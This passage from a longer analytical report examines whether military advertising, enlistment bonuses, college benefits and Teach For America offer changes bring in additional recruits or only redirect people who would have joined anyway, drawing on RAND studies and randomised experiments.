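There are no separate comparable figures for the Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps. Dertouzos estimates that their combined advertising, which cost over $100 million a year, brought in almost 14,000 contracts, at an average of less than $8,000 each. This is weaker evidence than the Army estimate. The data on their recruiters were poor, and in the same database the Army's recruiter numbers had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true ones. Records of advertising other than television were also incomplete. If the services bought other advertising at the same time as television,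 the estimated effect of television may include the effect of that other advertising.

### Gains and losses between services

The Navy experiment and Dertouzos's analysis of the 1984 test suggest that the services took few recruits from one another in that period, and that advertising by one service may have raised enlistment in the others. This is plausible because an Air Force commercial may lead some viewers to consider military service for the first time and then join the Army.

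By 2002–04 the relationship seems to have changed. The 2009 study found that television advertising by the other services reduced Army contracts and cancelled about half the Army's gain from its own advertising. The Marine Corps and the Air Force had increased their spending considerably since the 1980s, while the Army was buying less traditional advertising, so the services may have been competing harder for the same people. The difference could also be due to the methods, because the later result is an association and the Navy's came from an experiment.

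Advertising still seems to have added some recruits to the armed forces as a whole, but the estimate of how many is unreliable. A separate regression for all four services attributes nearly 40,000 contracts a year to advertising. The estimates for the Army (13,000) and the other three services (14,000) add up to only 27,000, and competition between services should have made the combined effect smaller than that sum. Dertouzos warns that gaps in the data may have inflated the estimates.

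### The Army's current models

RAND's Recruiting Resource Model (2018) combines these estimates for planning. It relates the Army's monthly mix of recruiters, advertising and incentives to how many people sign contracts and how many start training, accounting for eligibility rules and training places. In its data, recruiters, television advertising and incentives were all associated with more contracts. The return on each depended on the recruiting environment, eligibility policy and, above all, how many people the Army was trying to recruit.

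RAND's 2023 update, *A Revised Recruiting Resource Model for Achieving the Army Personnel Strategy*, added digital advertising to the model. It still found television, and to a lesser extent recruiters, more cost-effective than bonuses. *An Integrated Model of Recruiting Resources* (Calkins, Wenger and colleagues, 2025) added data for fiscal years 2019 to 2022 and modelled the regular Army and the Army Reserve together. It estimates that digital advertising, including streaming video, is now the cheapest way to obtain contracts, and that cable and broadcast television has almost no effect. Bonuses have a limited effect, though apparently a larger one in the Reserve. It recommends moving money from bonuses to digital advertising and spending more on recruiting overall.

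Young people have moved away from broadcast television, so a decline in its effect is plausible. Such changes also mean that an estimate of advertising's effect can go out of date within a few years. Digital advertising's rank may be too high, because digital campaigns can target people who have searched for military jobs or visited a recruiting website, many of whom are already thinking of enlisting. If spending rises when more of these people are online, an estimate based on past data may include recruits who would have enlisted anyway, as a count of leads does. The Army could check by withholding digital advertising from a random set of areas and counting enlistments in all the services.

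Speed matters as well as cost when a service is short of people. *Recruiting Strategies to Support the Army's All-Volunteer Force* (Orvis, Garber and colleagues, 2016) compares a mix of television advertising and incentives with a strategy that relies mainly on incentives, because incentives increase recruitment faster. If the Army discovers in June that it will miss its September target, it might sensibly pay for bonuses even if advertising is cheaper per recruit.

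### The recovery after 2023

US recruiting has recovered since the shortfalls of 2022 and 2023, and an advertising campaign could easily claim the credit. The Army went from missing its goal by 15,319 people in fiscal 2023 to beating it by 29 in fiscal 2026, an improvement of 15,348. A lower goal accounts for 4,000 of that, or about 26%. The other 11,348 are a real increase in recruits, and there are several possible explanations for them:

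- **The economy.** Calkins and colleagues find that economic conditions remain an important predictor of enlistment contracts.
- **Eligibility.** A service can accept people whom it would previously have turned away. Since 2022 the Army has also run preparatory courses for applicants who fall just short of its test-score or body-fat standards.
- **Bonuses and recruiters.** The services spent heavily on bonuses over the period, and changes in recruiters' numbers, quotas or rewards would also affect the count.
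- **Advertising.** The Army may have gained from better campaigns or from a shift towards digital media.
- **Timing.** A service can start one year with more people who signed up in the year before.

Official figures can separate a few of these. Anyone can subtract the change in the goal, as above. The number of people waiting in the Delayed Entry Program at the start and end of each year would show how much of the increase is due to timing. The number of recruits who would have failed the old entry standards would set an upper limit on the effect of looser rules, since some of them might have retaken the test or lost weight and joined anyway.

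The effects of the economy, bonuses, recruiters and advertising are much harder to separate when they all change across the country at about the same time. The 2025 model does not separate their effects on the recovery, because its data end in fiscal 2022, before the recovery began. It could predict how many contracts the new mix of resources should have produced, but only by assuming that each resource still worked as it did before. Calkins and colleagues found that recruiters had already become less effective in 2019–22, but could not say why or whether the change would last.

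The older estimates at least indicate how much advertising would have had to add to explain the whole recovery. Dertouzos estimated that in 2002–03 the Army could have gained another 12,000 contracts a year by spending more on advertising, particularly in magazines and on minority-audience cable channels. Better advertising would have had to add nearly that many people, and slightly more contracts, since some who sign never report for training. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect.

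The Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps also met their goals in fiscal 2026, which suggests a shared cause, such as the job market. This does not rule out advertising, because the services may have improved their campaigns together, and one service's campaign may have helped the rest, as Dertouzos thought it did in 1984. Comparing areas where advertising rose at different times, while accounting for local quotas and unemployment, would provide better evidence than the national totals.

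## Whether enlistment bonuses bring in new recruits or redirect existing ones

A service can offer a bonus in one area and not in another, so bonuses are easier to test than national advertising. But the results are easy to misread. If the Army raises its infantry bonus and more people join the infantry, some of them may be new to the military, while others would have enlisted anyway in another job, such as repairing trucks. In the early 1980s, the Department of Defense and some members of Congress expected larger bonuses to attract more high-quality recruits. Army managers told Polich and colleagues that they expected the bonuses to add few recruits but to lead many to choose different jobs. Congress ordered a test, which became the Enlistment Bonus Experiment.

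### The Enlistment Bonus Experiment

The experiment ran for 24 months from July 1982 in the areas around 66 military entrance processing stations, where applicants take their medical examination and choose a job. In areas with 70% of the nation's young people, the Army kept its existing offer of $5,000 for high-quality recruits who signed up for four years in certain hard-to-fill jobs, mostly in the infantry, armour and artillery. In areas with another 15%, it raised the bonus to $8,000. In the remaining areas, it paid $8,000 for four-year enlistments and added a $4,000 bonus for three-year enlistments, which had earned no bonus before.

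The researchers assigned areas at random to three groups, discarding any draw that left the groups too different in past enlistments, unemployment, wages, recruiters or quotas. They used the best balanced of 20 acceptable draws. They compared how much enlistments in each group had grown since the year before the test. A national recession or a rise in military pay would affect all three groups, so it would not look like an effect of the bonus. The researchers also adjusted for local changes in unemployment, wages, advertising and recruiter numbers, and estimated what would have happened if recruiters' effort had stayed the same.

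*Enlistment Among Applicants for Military Service* (Orvis, Gahart and Schutz, 1990) analysed a 1983 survey of applicants, which suggests that the Army carried out the plan properly. But the Army could not advertise the new bonuses on national television because the offer differed from place to place, so a permanent national bonus might have had a larger effect.

Polich and colleagues treated enlistment as a series of decisions: whether to join, which job to train for and how long to serve. They estimated the effect of bonuses on each decision separately, among people who had already made the previous one.

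| Change among high-quality recruits, compared with the $5,000 offer | $8,000 for four years | $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three |
|---|---|---|
| Total Army enlistments | +4.1% | +5.0% |
| Share of recruits choosing a bonus job | +31.7% | +41.5% |
| Share of those in bonus jobs signing for four years | +15.3% | +0.4% |
| Share of those in bonus jobs signing for three years | −28.5% | +87.4% |

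These are proportional changes, so the share choosing a bonus job rose by nearly a third under the $8,000 offer, not by 31.7 percentage points. The effects multiply, so four-year contracts in the bonus jobs rose by 58% under that offer (1.041 × 1.317 × 1.153 = 1.58), while the Army's total rose by only 4.1%.

The $4,000 bonus mainly lengthened service. Most of the extra three-year recruits would otherwise have signed for two years. The share of recruits signing for four years hardly changed, although some people had feared that the bonus would tempt them to sign for three instead.

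### Who received the larger bonus

Polich and colleagues also projected how many high-quality contracts the Army would sign in a year if it made the same offer nationwide. The table gives their rounded projections for the $5,000 and $8,000 offers.

| High-quality contracts in a year | $5,000 offer | $8,000 offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus jobs | 13,800 | 18,900 | +5,100 |
| Other Army jobs | 42,400 | 39,600 | −2,800 |
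| All Army jobs | 56,200 | 58,500 | +2,300 |

The larger bonus brought 5,100 more recruits into the jobs eligible for it, but more than half of them would otherwise have gone into other Army jobs.

The same projections show roughly how many people the Army would pay without changing their decision to enlist. About 15,600 people would sign for four years in a bonus job and qualify for the $8,000. They divide as follows:

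- About 9,900 would have signed the same kind of contract for $5,000.
- About 3,400 would have joined the Army anyway, but in another job or for a shorter term.
- At most 2,300 would not have joined the Army without the larger bonus.

At least 85% of those paid would have enlisted anyway. The true share is higher if some of the 2,300 took jobs that paid no bonus, as people sometimes do when an advertised benefit first brings them to a recruiter. The experiment cannot show how many of the 9,900 needed the original $5,000, because the Army would not reduce the bonus anywhere.

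The estimated 4.1% increase has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 9%. If the rise was 9%, additional recruits could make up nearly a third of those paid the bonus. Polich and colleagues also counted only Army enlistments, so some of the 2,300 might otherwise have joined the Navy or another service.

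They estimate that each additional recruit cost about $16,000, a figure they call crude. In an average area, 71 high-quality people enlisted each month, and the larger bonus added 2.8. The Army would pay an extra $3,000 to about 15.5 people, or $46,500 in all, which is roughly $16,000 for each recruit added.

The published cost per additional recruit leaves out people who moved into the bonus jobs from elsewhere in the Army. The Army pays each of them, and each new recruit in those jobs, the full $8,000 and not just the extra $3,000. In the national projection, the Army's spending on these bonuses rises from about $49 million to $125 million a year. Dividing the increase by the 2,300 additional recruits gives about $33,000 each, twice the published figure. The same calculation for the offer that included a three-year bonus gives about $30,000. Both figures still omit the money saved when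 some recruits gave up smaller bonuses in other jobs, and the added cost of college benefits for which others may have become eligible.

Judging the bonus only by its cost per new recruit understates its value if the Army also wanted to fill combat jobs and keep people for longer. The $8,000 offer increased the total years of service recruits committed to by 6.1%, at a cost of about $6,600 for each extra year. Whether that is good value depends on how much more the Army needed infantrymen than the people it lost from other jobs.

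### College benefits and the other services

An earlier experiment, the Educational Assistance Test Program, covered more than one service. From December 1980 to September 1981, the services offered different college benefits in different parts of the country. Under the existing scheme, recruits could save up to $2,700 towards college, and the government added two dollars for each dollar they saved. The Army also paid a supplement of up to $6,000 to high-quality recruits in certain jobs.

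One version of the test doubled the Army's maximum supplement to $12,000 in some areas. Fernandez (1982), in *Enlistment Effects and Policy Implications of the Educational Assistance Test Program*, reports that the Army's high-quality male enlistments rose by 32.3% in those areas compared with the same months a year earlier, and by 21.7% in the control areas. Dividing 1.323 by 1.217 gives an increase of about 9% from the larger supplement. It did not reduce Navy or Air Force enlistments in those areas, so the extra Army recruits probably did not come from either service. The study left out the Marine Corps, which ran its test differently.

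Another version offered the same tuition and living allowances in every service and dropped the Army's supplement. High-quality enlistments rose by 10% in the Navy and 8% in the Air Force, but fell by 6% in the Army. Fernandez attributes the fall to the Army losing its advantage over the other services. If each service had started with 1,000 high-quality recruits, the Navy and the Air Force would have gained 180 between them and the Army would have lost 60, for a net gain of 120.

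The results also show that counting only recruits in subsidised jobs can miss additional recruits. In the Army, enlistments in jobs that qualified for the $12,000 supplement rose enough to account for the whole gain in enlistments. In the Air Force, many of the people the new benefits attracted chose jobs that did not qualify for them. They may have come for the college money and then found a job they preferred.

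Polich and colleagues warn against directly comparing the 9% gain with the 4 to 5% gain from larger cash bonuses. Under the larger supplement, a recruit could accumulate as much as $20,100 for college, and nobody yet knew how many recruits would claim the money. GAO's *The Cost Effectiveness of an Education Assistance Program (GI Bill)* argued that the test was too limited in scope to justify new legislation.

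### The 2+2+4 experiment

In 1989 the Army wanted to offer college money to people who would serve only a short term in non-combat jobs. Congress had stopped such payments because it thought short terms were poor value. The offer might attract students who would not commit to a longer term, but it might also lead people who would have served four years to serve only two.

The Army's compromise, called 2+2+4, offered recruits $8,000 towards college in return for two years of active duty after training and two years in a part-time reserve unit. They spent the rest of their eight-year obligation, about four years, in the Individual Ready Reserve. *Enlistment Effects of the 2+2+4 Recruiting Experiment* (Buddin, 1991) describes two linked tests of this offer, which ran from July 1989 to September 1990.

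In the job-offer test, the Army's job-reservation computer made the 2+2+4 option available to a random 70% of qualified applicants when they met a job counsellor. This randomisation let the test measure precisely how the option changed people's choice of job and length of service. The test was a poor measure of market expansion, because applicants who came in after hearing about 2+2+4 were as likely as anyone else to be among the 30% who could not have it, so the people the offer attracted would be in both groups.

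The geographic test was designed to find those people. Recruiting areas with 20% of the country's young people did not have the programme, areas with another 20% offered it to every qualified applicant, and areas with the other 60% ran the job-offer test. The table shows high-quality contracts for men.

| Areas | 15 months before | 15 months of the test | Growth | Growth relative to areas without the offer |
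|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 12,801 | 14,357 | 12.2% | – |
| Offer to all who qualified | 13,239 | 15,228 | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Offer to a random 70% | 37,616 | 43,622 | 16.0% | 3.4% |

Enlistments rose by 15% in the areas with the full offer, but they also rose by 12.2% where the Army offered nothing new, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the offer's effect. The estimate for the areas with the full offer is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the estimate for the larger group of areas is statistically significant. After adjusting for economic conditions and recruiting, Buddin puts the expansion at about 3%.

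Among men who could choose 2+2+4, 10% to 12% of high-quality contracts used it. If the offer raised total enlistments by 3%, then about 25% to 30% of the men who took it would not otherwise have enlisted in the Army. For the $8,000 bonus, that share was at most 15%. One likely reason for the difference is that the bonus went largely to people already willing to sign the same contract for $5,000. Just before the 2+2+4 test, by contrast, two-year recruits in these jobs could get only the basic college benefit open to everyone in the services, without the Army's $8,000 supplement.

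The programme also redirected few people. In the job-offer test, the share signing for two years rose from about 21% to 24%, mostly because fewer people signed for three years. The share entering the jobs in the programme rose by three percentage points. As in the bonus experiment, the estimate of market expansion is for the Army, not the military as a whole.

### Why later estimates differ

A later analysis of the Enlistment Bonus Experiment was less favourable, finding that the bonuses did not substantially increase the number of recruits. Wing and Sullivan (2013), in *Using Skill Channeling Experiments to Identify the Long Term Effects*, used personnel records for nearly 484,000 men who joined the Army between July 1980 and July 1984. They mainly wanted to study how different military jobs affect people's later lives, and they could use the experiment for this only if the bonuses changed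 which jobs people chose without changing who joined, so they checked that first. The larger bonuses did raise the share of high-quality recruits choosing a bonus job by about seven percentage points, from about 20%. This is an increase of about 35%, close to the original estimates.

A much larger estimate comes from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Between 2004 and 2008, the share of Army recruits who received a bonus rose from about 40% to 70%, and the average bonus rose from $5,600 to $18,000. Asch, Heaton and colleagues (2010), in *Do Bonuses Affect Enlistment and Reenlistment?*, estimate that this growth produced 26,700 high-quality enlistments over the period, 25% more than the Army would otherwise have had. Even on this estimate, four in five of the high-quality recruits would have joined without the increase.

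| Study | Bonuses compared | Method | Effect on the Army's high-quality enlistments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polich and colleagues | $8,000 against $5,000, 1982–84 | Experiment, holding recruiters' effort constant | +4.1% (about −1% to +9%) |
| Wing and Sullivan | The same | The same experiment, using actual enlistments | −1% (about −10% to +9%) |
| Asch and colleagues | Growth in bonuses, 2004–08 | Statistical model | +25% |

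The two analyses of the experiment conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals, shown in the table, overlap almost completely. Wing and Sullivan's data are compatible with no effect, but also with the 4.1% that Polich and colleagues found. Wing and Sullivan consider a 4% effect small and say it is hard to estimate precisely with their data. An effect of that size may be small enough to ignore when studying veterans' later lives, but 2,300 high-quality recruits a year would matter to the Army.

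The analyses also measure different things. Polich and colleagues estimated how many more people the Army could have enlisted if recruiters had kept up their effort, while Wing and Sullivan counted how many more it did enlist after recruiters had eased off because recruiting had become easier. On the original model, with quotas unchanged, that reduction in effort would reduce a 4.1% increase to about 3.2%. Wing and Sullivan also did not adjust for local advertising or unemployment, and the Army's national advertising had grown less in the areas with larger bonuses.

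Higher spending probably explains much of the difference between either analysis and the 2010 estimate. Asch and colleagues put the cost of an additional high-quality recruit at $44,900. Consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1983 and 2008, so the earlier range of $16,000 to $33,000 would be roughly $35,000 to $70,000 in 2008 dollars. The later bonuses may therefore have been no more effective per dollar. The Army was spending far more and paying bonuses in many more jobs, so a person who would enlist only as a mechanic had a better chance of being offered a bonus.

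Recruiting conditions may have contributed too. In 1982–84 unemployment averaged over 9% and recruiters were meeting their quotas easily, so they had less reason to pursue every extra person a bonus made willing to join. In 2004–08 the wars were discouraging enlistment, and there may have been more people a large payment could persuade. Bonuses have only a limited effect in RAND's 2025 model, so their effect may have weakened since 2008.

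The method used for 2004–08 is weaker than an experiment. It may understate the effect of bonuses if the Army raised them when it expected a bad recruiting year. It may also overstate it by including the effect of job counsellors' work. *The Time Is Now* (Cox 2003) found this mistake in most studies of bonuses.

It is also unclear how many of the 26,700 were additional to the military as a whole. While the Army was paying bonuses to more of its recruits, the Navy was paying them to fewer. Some people who chose the Army for $18,000 might have joined the Navy if the Army had offered less.

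### Counting the whole market

To find out whether a bonus adds people to a profession, an evaluator has to count the people entering the subsidised jobs, the same employer's other jobs, and jobs with other employers in the profession. The evaluator also needs the same counts from comparable places without the bonus. If the bonus causes the subsidised jobs to gain 100 people and the employer's other jobs to lose 60, the employer has gained 40. If other employers lose 30, the profession has gained only 10. The bonus might still be worthwhile if the subsidised jobs were hard to fill, but its sponsor should not report 100 additional entrants to the profession.

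One employer can rarely measure alone whether bonuses bring in new recruits. Cox points out that the Navy could test whether bonuses move recruits between its own jobs. To measure whether bonuses bring more people into the military as a whole, the services would have to vary them together across recruiting districts, much as they varied college benefits in 1980–81. Evaluators should also keep counting enlistments after the bonus ends, because a fall below the usual level may mean that the bonus brought forward people who would have joined later.

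A bonus's effect on total enlistments is much harder to measure than its effect on enlistments in the subsidised jobs, because the expected change is a small fraction of a large number that varies for many other reasons. In the 1982–84 experiment, the $8,000 offer's effect on job choice was nine times its standard error, while its effect on total enlistments was less than twice its standard error. A smaller study could easily find clear redirection and no statistically significant increase in the total, even if the bonus had added people. Such a study should therefore report the range of effects on total enlistments that its data cannot rule out.

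## Experiments with offers to admitted Teach For America applicants

The military experiments compared whole areas, because a service has no list of the people who considered enlisting but didn't. TFA has a record of everyone it admits, including those who decline, so researchers can vary the offer between individuals and track what each person does. In two experiments, researchers changed the offer slightly and measured how many more people started teaching through TFA. After the later experiment, they also searched for every participant, whether or not they had joined TFA, to find out how many of the extra recruits would have been teaching anyway.

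### One sentence in an offer letter

In the 2011–12 admissions season, TFA received roughly 50,000 applications and admitted 8,245 people, who had about two weeks to accept. Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler (2017, *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?*) randomly chose 3,348 of them to receive an offer letter with one extra sentence at the end. The sentence said that more than 84% of those admitted the year before had decided to join, and that the writer hoped the recipient would too. Another 3,337 received the standard letter, which already expressed a similar hope, so any effect probably came from the figure. TFA staff who dealt with the admitted applicants did not know which letter each had received.

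The sentence raised acceptances by 1.8 percentage points. The table shows results for both groups into the second year of teaching. Its first row gives 1.7 points rather than 1.8 because the table's estimates adjust for when people applied and whether TFA gave them the place they wanted.

| Stage | Share with the standard letter | Increase with the extra sentence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
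| Accepted the offer | 77.3% | 1.7 |
| Attended summer training | 69.4% | 1.5 |
| Started teaching, autumn 2012 | 68.1% | 1.7 |
| Teaching in spring 2013 | 64.3% | 1.5 |
| Returned for a second year, autumn 2013 | 58.0% | 2.9 |

By the second autumn a quarter of those who had accepted the standard offer had left, but the gap between the two groups was no smaller. There is therefore no sign that people who joined because of a single sentence left sooner than others. The gap appears to have grown to 2.9 points, but this may be chance, since each estimate has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points. With errors of that size, the effect on acceptance could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 4 points. Adjusting for sex, race, income and other characteristics raises the estimated effect on acceptance to 2.2 points and makes it statistically significant.

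An effect of about 2 points looks small partly because most people accept anyway. Of 100 admits who receive the standard letter, 77 accept, so the sentence has only 23 people left to persuade. Researchers who study persuasion therefore divide the effect by the share who would otherwise have said no:

$$\text{persuasion rate} = \frac{y_T - y_C}{1 - y_C}$$

Here y_T is the share accepting with the sentence and y_C the share accepting without it. Coffman and colleagues report a persuasion rate of 8.4%, presumably calculated from unrounded figures, since 1.8 divided by 22.7 is 7.9%. For comparison, they cite 11% for door-to-door fundraising, which takes far more work than adding a line to an email.

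A persuasion rate can be high even when few of the people who joined needed persuading. About 79 of every 100 people who got the new letter accepted, and roughly two of those 79 did so because of the sentence. The other 77 would have accepted with the standard letter too.

The effect was larger among people who were less sure. In Coffman and colleagues' model, admits take a high acceptance rate as a sign that the job is good, and they accept if they believe the rate is above a personal threshold. The sentence can therefore change the minds only of people just short of their threshold, and only if they would have guessed less than 84%. In a survey the following June, people who had received the standard letter guessed 68% on average. Given that guess, the model predicts a larger effect in groups where between 66% and 77% accept after receiving the standard letter.

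Three groups fell in that range: admits who did not get both their first-choice region and first-choice subject, those whom interviewers rated below the median for fit with TFA, and those who said they had been uncertain about joining. The sentence raised the share with TFA by about 3 to 5 percentage points in these groups and had no measurable effect among everyone else. Of the people who had been certain, 95% accepted after receiving the standard letter, so the sentence could have persuaded very few more of them.

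The researchers had some freedom in choosing these groups, and they learned about the fit scores only after the experiment. But they got the same pattern when they used a predicted probability of joining in place of each group. After people had read the letter, TFA asked them how certain they had been, but the sentence did not change their answers.

TFA later added a similar line to all its offer letters. This makes sense for TFA, because the line costs nothing and more people come. The table doesn't show whether the teaching profession gained anyone, because it counts only people working through TFA. An admit who turned TFA down might have taken a job at a private school or trained through another route. Any number of the 60 or so extra people who accepted, from none to all, might have taught anyway.

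### Money before the first pay cheque

Joining TFA can be expensive. New teachers attend a summer training course, often move to another city, and may wait months for their first salary. TFA offers them grants and interest-free loans. The total is normally what TFA estimates a person will need to spend, minus what it estimates they can contribute.

However, the offer can never exceed the expected expenses. Suppose two people each have expected expenses of $6,000. One has $1,000 available and is offered $5,000, which covers the gap. The other has no savings and a $500 bill to pay, and so needs $6,500 but is offered $6,000. About a tenth of the people who applied for this money had a negative expected contribution, like the second person, and so were likely to be left short.

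Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019), in *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, randomly increased the financial aid offered to some of the 7,295 people who applied for it before the 2015, 2016 and 2017 school years. At first they offered one group an extra $600 in grants and another an extra $600 in loans, while a control group received the usual offer. Partway through 2016 they added a fourth group, which was offered an extra $1,200 in grants. None of the applicants knew that their offer had been increased.

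The extra money made no difference for most people, but it did for the tenth in the greatest financial need, a group of 767. On average, they had $241 in the bank, about $6,500 of credit card debt and nearly $20,000 of private student loans. With the usual offer, 61% of them were teaching for TFA on the first day of school. An extra $600 loan raised that by 12.2 percentage points, an extra $600 grant by 11.4 and an extra $1,200 grant by 17.1.

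A result that appears in only one group out of ten may be due to chance, since examining more groups makes a false positive more likely. Coffman and colleagues noticed the pattern after two years, so they used the third year to test it. They repeated the same offers for the neediest people and raised the extra amount to $1,800 for most of the others. The neediest were again more likely to join, by 9.8 percentage points with the loan, 14.8 with the smaller grant and 21.9 with the larger one. Only the last difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, as the groups were small that year. The $1,800 had no consistent effect on the better-off applicants, even though it made their average offer 59% larger.

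Loans worked about as well as grants, which suggests that these people already wanted the job but lacked the cash to start it. If they had joined because the extra money made the job pay better, grants should have worked better than loans, which they had to repay in 18 monthly instalments from January of their first teaching year. The experiment rules out grants being better by more than about 4 points for a $600 offer. These people's difficulty in borrowing elsewhere is further evidence that they were short of cash. Of the neediest people in the control group who said they needed more than TFA had offered, 24% had been refused credit at least once, compared with 14% of the others.

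A recruiter who increased everyone's grant would therefore spend about nine-tenths of the extra money on people whose decisions it did not affect. Even among the neediest applicants, most of the extra money would go to people who would have joined anyway, as with the Army's enlistment bonuses.

### Finding the people who did not join

Coffman and colleagues emailed all the participants a survey in May 2018 to learn what people would have done instead. Among the neediest participants, each extra $100 went with a rise of 1.11 points in the share teaching anywhere in the first year, and a fall of 1.13 points in the share working in private-sector jobs such as business or law. Those jobs paid an average of $42,692, slightly less than the $43,268 that people reported earning through TFA.

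But only 52.5% of the neediest group answered the survey, even though it took only a few minutes and guaranteed them $20 or $40. In the whole sample, people who had joined TFA were more likely to reply than people who had not (40.6% against 32%). The most important people to reach were those who couldn't afford to join TFA and took teaching jobs near home, and they may have had little interest in a survey about TFA's funding.

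Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2023, *Liquidity for Teachers*) therefore had seven research assistants spend 13 months searching LinkedIn for all 7,295 people by name, university and graduation year. Where LinkedIn was not enough, the assistants tried school staff directories, public payroll records, Twitter and wedding pages. They recorded whether each person was teaching in each school year, without knowing who had been offered extra money. The researchers combined these data with the survey and with TFA's own records. The version published later in *Economics of Education Review* gives the same main estimates as the August 2023 manuscript.

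Some people in the control group, who received the usual offer, taught without joining TFA. In the neediest tenth of that group, 61.1% started with TFA, but at least 73.5% taught somewhere that year. So roughly a third of those who did not start with TFA taught elsewhere.

### How many of the extra recruits were additional

In the neediest tenth, each extra $100 raised the share starting with TFA by 1.80 percentage points. It raised the share teaching anywhere by 1.17 points in the first year, 0.70 in the second and 0.44 in the third. For every 100 people the money drew into TFA, there were therefore about 65 additional teachers in the first year, 39 in the second and 24 in the third.

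| School year after the offer | Increase in teaching anywhere per $100 (percentage points) | Additional teachers per 100 people drawn into TFA | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.17 | 65 | 25 to 105 |
| Second | 0.70 | 39 | −8 to 86 |
| Third | 0.44 | 24 | −28 to 77 |

In the first year, about 65 of the 100 would not otherwise have been teaching. The other 35 would have taught elsewhere, so the money only redirected them to TFA. The ranges are wide, and would be wider if they allowed for the uncertainty in the 1.80. A figure above 100 would mean that the money had also brought people into teaching outside TFA, which is unlikely. Only the first-year increase is clearly different from zero. The third-year estimate is compatible with anything from no gain to a lasting gain of more than half the people drawn in.

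The 100 people in this calculation are those who started with TFA because of the extra money. They are a small part of TFA's intake and of those offered the money. If TFA offers another $600 to 100 people in the neediest tenth, about 61 would start anyway and about 11 more would start because of the offer. About seven of those 11 would not otherwise have been teaching that year, so roughly one in ten of the 72 people who start is an additional teacher. TFA would have to make the larger offer to about 930 people for 100 more to start.

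TFA's own records would make the extra money look much more effective than the table does. The effect on TFA participation was still 1.58 points per $100 at the start of the second year, which is 88 people for every 100 drawn in. If TFA counted one year of teaching for each person present each autumn, it would credit the extra money with about 188 years of teaching over its two-year programme. The table's estimates imply that about 104 of those years were additional to the profession.

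### Why the number falls

The fall from 65 to 39 to 24 may be partly due to people giving up teaching, but the number also falls when people in the control group start teaching later, as with the early entrants in the invented programme. The fall therefore doesn't show that 41 people gave up teaching.

The number of additional teachers falls by 26 between the first year and the second. Those 26 could all have quit, or they could all still be teaching but would have found a teaching job by then without help. The difference between the groups is the same either way, but a school that wants experienced teachers would much prefer that they were still teaching.

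TFA's records suggest that some recruits left teaching and that others would have entered it a year later without TFA. If the number drawn into TFA fell from 100 to 88 by the second autumn, departures from TFA can explain at most about 12 of the missing 26, and fewer if some of those who left kept teaching elsewhere. The remaining 14 or so would be people who would have entered teaching by another route a year later. This split is rough because it relies on several uncertain estimates.

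The effect may not have fallen between the first and second years. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). When the researchers leave out people whose work they could not trace, the p-value is 0.51.

By the third year nobody had a TFA commitment left, and teaching became less common in both groups. In the neediest control group, the share teaching fell from 68.6% in the second year to 56.6%. Some people who would never have taught without the extra $600 may have left then, along with many of those who had always intended to.

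### What the missing records could change

The assistants found some employment information for 6,036 of the 7,295 people, or 83%. TFA's records and the survey fill many of the remaining gaps. In the neediest control group, the combined data cover 93% of people in the first year, 84% in the second and 87% in the third. The main estimates count anyone with no record for a year as not teaching that year. Leaving these people out instead gives effects of 1.12, 0.75 and 0.64 points per $100 in the three years, which would mean 62, 42 and 36 additional teachers for every 100 people drawn into TFA. The second-year effect is then statistically significant.

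People who received larger offers were no more or less likely to have a record, which is reassuring, but the people missing from each group could still differ in how many were teaching. Suppose 16% of each group is missing in the second year, and half of those missing from the control group are teaching, but only a quarter of those missing from the group offered $600 more. Counting them correctly would add 8 percentage points to the control group's teaching rate and 4 to the other group's. The estimated effect of the $600 in that year is 4.2 points, so this fairly modest imbalance would almost eliminate it. Nothing suggests that the missing people really divide this way.

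The estimated effect depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for people teaching outside TFA. With only TFA's records and the survey, the first-year effect on teaching anywhere would have been 1.63 points per $100. It fell to 1.17 when the researchers added the public records, because they found more people who were teaching without TFA. Coffman and colleagues expect that counting missing people as non-teachers makes their estimates too low, if anything. But the estimates could be too high if a more thorough search would again have found teachers mainly in the control group.

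The researchers' search found the right LinkedIn profile for 529 (92%) of the 575 people who had given their profile's address in the 2018 survey. People who volunteer their profile are probably easier to find than most, so the rate may be lower for everyone else. Using only the records that the assistants were confident about barely changes the results.

The third-year data are the weakest, because TFA's records stop after two years, leaving only the survey and public records. Coffman and colleagues point out that these two sources alone would not have detected the money's effect on joining TFA in the first year, which is clear in TFA's own records. The lack of a significant result in the third year is therefore poor evidence that the effect had gone.

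The follow-up is still better evidence than people's plans. In the 2019 analysis, each extra $100 offered appeared to raise the share of applicants teaching two years after they would have started by 1.16 percentage points. In the follow-up, the estimate for the same school year is 0.44 points. The earlier figure covered only survey respondents, and two of the three cohorts were predicting what they would be doing. Counting everyone who planned to teach as a teacher raises the follow-up's estimate from 0.44 to 0.60. Evaluators who ask recruits what they expect to be doing in two years should probably check later what those recruits actually did.

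### What an additional year of teaching cost

Loans cost much less than grants if people repay them. Coffman and colleagues consider a government that borrows at 6% and makes interest-free loans to the neediest group. Each $100 lent costs it about $7.50. Using their estimated effects for all three years, that comes to $328 per additional year of teaching, or $647 if only the first year's effect is real. A $100 grant could cost the full $100, or up to about $4,300 per additional year.

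The loan figures assume that everybody repays. The borrowers have large debts and little in the bank, and if a tenth of the money were never repaid, the cost would more than double, though it would still be a small fraction of a teacher's salary. A government would also have to identify the people who needed the money, as TFA did by asking for tax returns, pay slips and details of debts. Lending the same sum to everyone would cost about ten times as much and, judging by the other nine-tenths of the sample, would add hardly anyone more. Scholarships and bonuses for teachers are usually less targeted, and they often pay out too late to help people who lack the cash to move.

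### Who was in the experiment

The neediest tenth were only about 4% of everyone TFA admitted in those three years. Their average age was 28, a little older than the rest, and only about a quarter were in their last year of university. The whole sample was also unusually committed, since TFA had already selected them and most applied for funding only after agreeing to join. Only 9% turned down TFA's offer, but about a quarter were absent on the first day of school. So the money mostly helped people keep to a decision they had already made, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether a loan would attract someone who had never considered teaching.

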